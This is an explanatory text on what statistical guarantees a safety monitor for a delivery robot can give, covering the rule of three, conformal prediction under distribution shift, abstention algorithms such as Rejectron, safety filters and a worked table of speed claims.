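Suppose the delivery robot describes each pass with 1,000 measurements, one of its speed and the rest from its camera. It compares passes using King and Zeng's distance, which divides the difference in each measurement by that measurement's recorded range, then averages the results. The recorded speeds span 0.8 metres per second, so a pass at 1.6 metres per second differs from a recorded pass at 1.2 by half the range. If all the other measurements match, the distance between the two passes is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. If someone then hangs a poster in the corridor, changing 50 of the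 camera measurements by half their range, a pass at the recorded speed is 0.025 from the same recording. That is 50 times as far, so any distance limit high enough to include the pass with the poster also includes the faster pass.

The engineer can fix this by checking speed separately against its recorded range, which would flag the pass at 1.6 metres per second even if the corridor looks familiar. But this wouldn't help with a wet floor that the camera can't distinguish from a dry one. A pass over the wet floor at 1.0 metre per second would match the recordings in every measurement, so no limit on those measurements could separate it from the safe passes. The robot would need a sensor that can detect water.

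## What a safety monitor can guarantee inside, near and outside the demonstrated region

Even if the delivery robot had a water sensor and its recordings included everything that affects safety, its monitor couldn't guarantee that the next pass will harm nobody. An engineer can instead prove limits on the rate of harm, such as "at most 1.5% of passes like these harm someone", but only under conditions on where the next pass comes from. Those conditions are realistic at speeds the operator often used and harder to meet just above them. At 1.6 metres per second, nobody can meet them from the recordings alone.

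### How much 200 harmless passes prove

Let p be the chance that a pass harms someone, averaged over the situations in which passes happen. If passes are independent, the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With more than about 30 passes, the result is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula of this kind for small trials because it also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula.

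| Passes, none harmful | 95% limit on p | 99% limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

This formula gives the earlier limits for the operator's passes, about 1.5% for the whole record and 45% for the five fastest passes alone.

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a starting opinion, which can determine the answer when the data contain no failures. For example, an engineer might think that the rate above 1.1 metres per second is either 0.1% or 10%. If the engineer starts by giving the higher rate a probability of 10%, five harmless passes lower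 that probability to 6%. If the engineer starts at 50%, the same passes lower it only to 37%.

The limit also relies on the passes being independent. If the operator made ten passes a day for 20 days, and whatever makes a pass dangerous (a freshly polished floor, say) lasts all day, the record counts as only 20 observations and the limit rises from 1.5% to 14%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when an assessor doubts independence, a growing record of failure-free tests eventually undermines confidence in the software. One explanation is that strongly linked outcomes would also produce a very long clean record, so such a record strengthens the doubt about independence.

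Seeing no harm in 200 passes also limits the estimated rate of harm only if somebody was looking for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a study searched for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. If the staff in the corridor notice only half of the harmful passes, the limit doubles from 1.5% to 3%. The usual assumption that every demonstration kept the constraint is no substitute for observing 200 harmless passes.

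### A rate is not a verdict on one pass

Suppose that 1% of the operator's passes are at a blind corner by the stairs, and that a pass there always harms someone. There is a 13% chance that none of 200 passes happened at that corner. The engineer would then correctly report a harm rate of at most 1.5%, since the actual rate is 1%. But that bound doesn't help when the robot is about to turn the corner, where harm is certain. If a new delivery route puts one in five passes at that corner, the rate of harm rises to 20%, although neither the corridor nor the robot has changed.

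The limit therefore applies to the mix of situations in which the system passed its tests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies how much of the evidence still applies when that mix changes. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because hazardous conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with these beliefs and the test results.

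After 200 failure-free scenarios in summer, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

The delivery robot's engineer could use the same argument to justify moving the robot to a quieter wing. The argument wouldn't justify the faster pass, because the engineer would have to assume that 1.6 metres per second is no more dangerous than 1.2.

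### Ranges from conformal prediction

A monitor can give more specific answers if it predicts something measurable, such as how close the robot will come to the person. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, works with any prediction model. It puts a range around each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to use a model that someone already trusts rather than a new way to predict.

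Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version, which would work like this for the robot:

1. The engineer fits a model that predicts the closest distance, using older passes.
2. For each of the 200 recorded passes, the engineer calculates how far the prediction was from the distance that the robot actually left.
3. The engineer sorts these 200 errors and picks the 181st smallest, because 90% of 201 is 180.9. Say it is 8 centimetres.
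4. For a new pass with a predicted distance of 60 centimetres, the monitor reports a range of 52 to 68.

The guarantee requires only that the new pass is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 201 passes is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so the probability that it is among the smallest 181 is 181/201, just over 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its larger errors lead to wider ranges.

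If the engineer uses only the five passes above 1.1, the rule requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which doesn't exist, so the 90% range is infinitely wide. Like the limit on harm, the guarantee is also an average, so the ranges could be wrong every time at the blind corner and still be right for 90% of passes overall.

### Reweighting for a robot that drives faster

A robot running late makes more fast passes than the operator did, so its passes aren't exchangeable with the recordings. Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect of such a change using 1,503 records of aerofoil noise. Ranges designed to contain 90% of the values contained 90.2% when the test records resembled the earlier ones, but 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of test records.

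They correct for this by weighting each recorded error by the density ratio w(x), which is how common a situation x is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old data. The new pass gets a weight too. Since its error is still unknown, the method treats it as infinitely large, and the share of the total weight that sits on this infinite error is

w(x) / [ w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) ]

With the correct weights, the ranges for the aerofoils contained 90.8% of the values. This percentage varied more from trial to trial because weighting lowers the effective sample size.

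When w(x) is large enough to put more than 10% of the weight on the infinite error, the 90% range has to include that error and becomes infinite. The next table shows this for a new pass between 1.1 and 1.2, the band that contains five of the operator's 200 passes. The table's figures hold if the late robot differs from the operator only in how often it uses this band.

| Share of the late robot's passes in the band | Density ratio | Weight on the infinite error | Effective sample size | 90% range |
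|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (as in the recordings) | 1 | 0.5% | 200 | Finite |
| 20% | 8 | 3.8% | 89 | Finite |
| 50% | 20 | 9.1% | 20 | Finite |
| 60% | 24 | 10.7% | 14 | Infinite |

An infinite range is correct but tells the robot nothing. It is still the better kind of failure, because the engineer can see it.

At 1.6 metres per second, the density ratio involves the same division by zero as inverse-probability weighting. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore assume that the new data include nothing that had zero probability in the old data, and *JAWS* (2022) states the same condition, which is positivity again. An engineer may not notice the problem because the ratio is estimated in practice, and a smooth model will return a finite number at 1.6, just as the logistic model gave a score of 6% to patients who never took the new drug. The software then prints an ordinary-looking range with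 no guarantee.

Even where the data overlap, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the ratio must be known or accurately approximated, which is hard when each situation is described by many measurements. The method also assumes that the same situation leads to the same outcomes as before, which is no longer true once a robot's brakes have worn.

### Refusing where candidate rules disagree

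Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the requirement that old and new data overlap, and instead let the learner refuse to answer. Their method, which handles yes-or-no labels, guarantees that few of the new cases it accepts will get the wrong label and that it will refuse few cases of the old kind. It needs labelled examples of old cases and unlabelled examples of new ones. The robot's engineer could collect the unlabelled examples by running the late robot's planner in simulation and logging the passes it proposes.

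The algorithm, called Rejectron, works in rounds:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier that agrees with h on the old examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. It refuses every case on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search among the remaining cases, and stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new examples.

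Few errors remain because the true rule is one of the candidates. It agrees with h on all the old examples, so if h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the accepted new examples, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind the algorithm is searching for, and the algorithm would keep searching. The algorithm never refuses a labelled example, so it seldom refuses similar cases.

The operator's passes fit both a limit of 2.0 and a limit of 1.2 on the robot's speed. If the planner often proposes 1.6, the two limits give different answers on many new examples, and the algorithm rejects that speed. But if only 1% of the proposals are at 1.6 and ε is 5%, the algorithm may stop early and accept them, regardless of how much damage each error could do, because the guarantee limits only the error rate and these proposals can't raise it above 5%.

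The proven limits are also loose. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a rule as simple as a single range of acceptable values. With 20,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled examples, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that the method rejects at most 9.4% of old cases and mislabels at most 19% of new ones. Halving both figures takes roughly four times as much data, and they prove that for some families of rules no method can improve much on this rate.

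No fixed limit on refusals can hold for all new data, because the right response to entirely unfamiliar data may be to refuse all of it. The refusal rate on new data is at most the rate on old data plus the *total variation distance* between the old and new data, which runs from 0 for identical data to 1 for data with no overlap. If the algorithm refuses 2% of old cases, and the late robot's proposals match the operator's passes except that 30% are at unrecorded speeds, the algorithm may refuse up to 32% of the proposals.

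### Newer results on when to stop

Later work has extended these guarantees to other settings. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects them with the apparently cruder task of deciding whether to trust a model on a new dataset at all. A learner can run this all-or-nothing test separately in many small regions to build a rule that accepts some cases and refuses others.

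*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to learning from demonstrations. The machine follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and checks it against a small group of other policies that also fit them. As soon as one of these would act differently, the machine stops or hands over to the expert. The size of the group doesn't depend on the length of the task. The learner again needs unlabelled data, which here means recordings of the states the expert visits in the new setting, without the expert's actions, such as dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city.

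They tested a practical version of the method in five simulated settings. In each, they took the performance gap between the expert and a machine that never hands over control, and measured how much of it the method could close by handing over in time.

| Change in the new setting | Share of the gap closed | Runs stopped in the old setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
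| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot with motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The method works only if the change leads to unfamiliar states while there is still time to act. When Goel and colleagues gave the walking robot a single shove at the start, handing over control did not help, because the later states looked like those in the demonstrations. The checking policies must also be able to disagree. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every recorded state, and policies trained only to copy the expert never disagreed. Likewise, if all the demonstrations are safe, models that have learned only to approve will probably never disagree.

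Goel and colleagues list three limitations: expert recordings from the new setting may not exist before the machine goes there, the machine may stop in almost every run there, and the theory assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a monitor that judges cases one at a time while an adversary inserts any number of unfamiliar ones. The monitor is penalized for mistakes and for needless refusals, meaning refusals of familiar cases, but not for refusing unfamiliar ones. If the distribution of familiar cases is known, a monitor applying a single-threshold rule, such as a speed limit, can keep to 32 mistakes and an average of two needless refusals over 10,000 decisions. If the distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes the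 unfamiliar cases in advance, the best balance is on the order of 100 of each. Cutting the mistakes to about 10 raises the needless refusals to about 1,000. For some rules, no method can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

The theory suits its own example, a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and loses a little time when the prediction is wrong. A hospital can't accept 32 mistakes while learning a good speed limit if each one injures someone.

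### What a refusal costs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. A machine that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so they maximise the product of the per-step probabilities. They prove that in general a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help indefinitely or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, the rate of questions can fall towards zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner asks whenever it is too far from the nearest state where it knows its intended action is right. Reducing the permitted distance makes the learner safer but more dependent on the mentor.

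All this assumes that someone can answer and that waiting is harmless. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a system that declines to advise on a patient's blood-pressure drug still leaves the patient on some dose, possibly zero. The fallback has outcomes of its own, so engineers need evidence about it as they do about any other action. If emergency braking in a busy corridor harms someone 0.5% of the time, and the passes that the monitor blocks would have harmed someone 0.2% of the time, the monitor makes the corridor more dangerous.

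Refusals may also fall mostly on the same people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven refusals can themselves cause harm, and that collecting more varied data is sometimes better. If the operator's recordings include few wheelchair users, a cautious robot will keep refusing to pass them, and parcels for their ward will arrive late.

The monitor's interventions also take the robot into new states. The operator never braked hard in the middle of a corridor, so no recording shows a robot standing there with people walking up behind it. The monitor flags this state as unfamiliar too and intervenes again, so the robot stays where it is. A guarantee of few interventions in familiar states doesn't cover what happens after the first intervention.

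Interventions also make it harder to learn whether the monitor was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using data logged before the intervention and a model of how other people would have reacted. If a monitor always blocks 1.6, the log will never contain an outcome at 1.6, however long the robot works, so it has the same gap as the operator's recordings.

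The level of detail in the log also matters. Salako and Muhammad compare logs that separate false alarms from missed dangers with logs that record only that the monitor was wrong. They show that an assessor using the less detailed logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

### A filter that avoids what it can't predict

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured the benefit and the drawback of treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Their safety filter uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts from camera images what each action will lead to. If the model predicts that an action leads towards failure, the filter substitutes a safer one.

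The predictions can be badly wrong where the model has no data. In one test, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden area, and the model predicted that a car driving in would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train several extra networks to make the same predictions, and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The filter then steers away early from situations the model can't predict, as it does from known hazards.

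Conformal prediction sets the threshold above which disagreement counts as too high. In the simulations, it guarantees that for at least 95% of new recordings of the familiar kind, disagreement stays below the threshold in at least 95% of the steps. Like any threshold set only on familiar data, it limits false alarms but not missed detections.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

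| Filter | Runs that failed | Runs left unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Learned from successful runs only | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, without separating random noise from unfamiliarity | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Adding unfamiliar situations to the known failures cut the failure rate by a third, but the filter overrode about five times as many actions, and a fifth of the runs still failed. In the last row, failures fell by another two points, but unfinished runs rose by 20 points.

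Seo and colleagues tested two safety filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 command sequences that had previously knocked over the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with the filter that also avoided unfamiliar situations.

In another of their tests, treating unfamiliar states as dangerous helped most when the data contained no examples of danger, as is usual for a learner that has only safe demonstrations. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, and the researchers scored each filter on how well it told safe states from unsafe ones, with 50% equal to chance. With only 1,000 safe recordings, the filter for known failures scored 50% and the one that also used unfamiliarity scored 84%. After they added 500 random drives, some of which hit the obstacle, both scored 97%.

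If even the replacement action would lead to an unfamiliar state, the filter stops the robot and signals for human help. This works for an arm beside a tower of blocks, because the arm can hold still at little risk.

### Three claims about the robot's speed

Before the delivery robot's engineer can write down what the monitor guarantees, she needs more data, because five harmless passes above 1.1 metres per second are too few to support a useful claim. The building manager still accepts a risk of up to 5% per pass, the unrealistically high figure from the earlier example. The engineer has the operator make 149 passes at 1.2 metres per second, the number required for a 2% limit, while someone watches for harm, and none occurs.

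| Speed (m/s) | Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 | At most 1.5% of passes harm someone | 195 recorded passes, none harmful | New passes have the operator's mix of speeds, places and people |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | The risk is at most 3% up to 1.3, rising to 5% at 1.5 | 149 passes at 1.2, none harmful | Risk changes by at most 0.1 per metre per second, and nobody can step out less than 1.2 metres ahead |
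| Above 1.5 | None, except that the monitor forbids these speeds where someone may step out a metre ahead | The robot hit the foam dummy at 1.5 and at 1.6 | The dummy, floor and brakes in the test match those in use |

The claims up to 1.5 also assume that the passes were independent and that someone would have noticed any harm. They hold with 95% confidence and describe rates, so neither guarantees that a particular pass at a particular corner is safe.

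The 1.5% figure applies to a robot that drives with the operator's mix of speeds, between 0.4 and 1.1 m/s. The recordings provide much less evidence about a robot that is running late and makes every pass at 1.1 m/s. Between 1.1 and 1.5 m/s, the claim depends on the cap on how quickly risk rises, a Lipschitz bound that no recording can confirm. The condition about people stepping out is needed because the robot takes 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s.

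When the planner proposes 1.6 m/s, the monitor rejects it and returns the fastest speed it can support. In an open corridor that is 1.5 m/s, which adds 2.5 seconds over 60 metres. An engineer who doesn't trust the cap can still rely on the trial at 1.2 m/s, in which case the robot arrives 12.5 seconds later than at 1.6 m/s.
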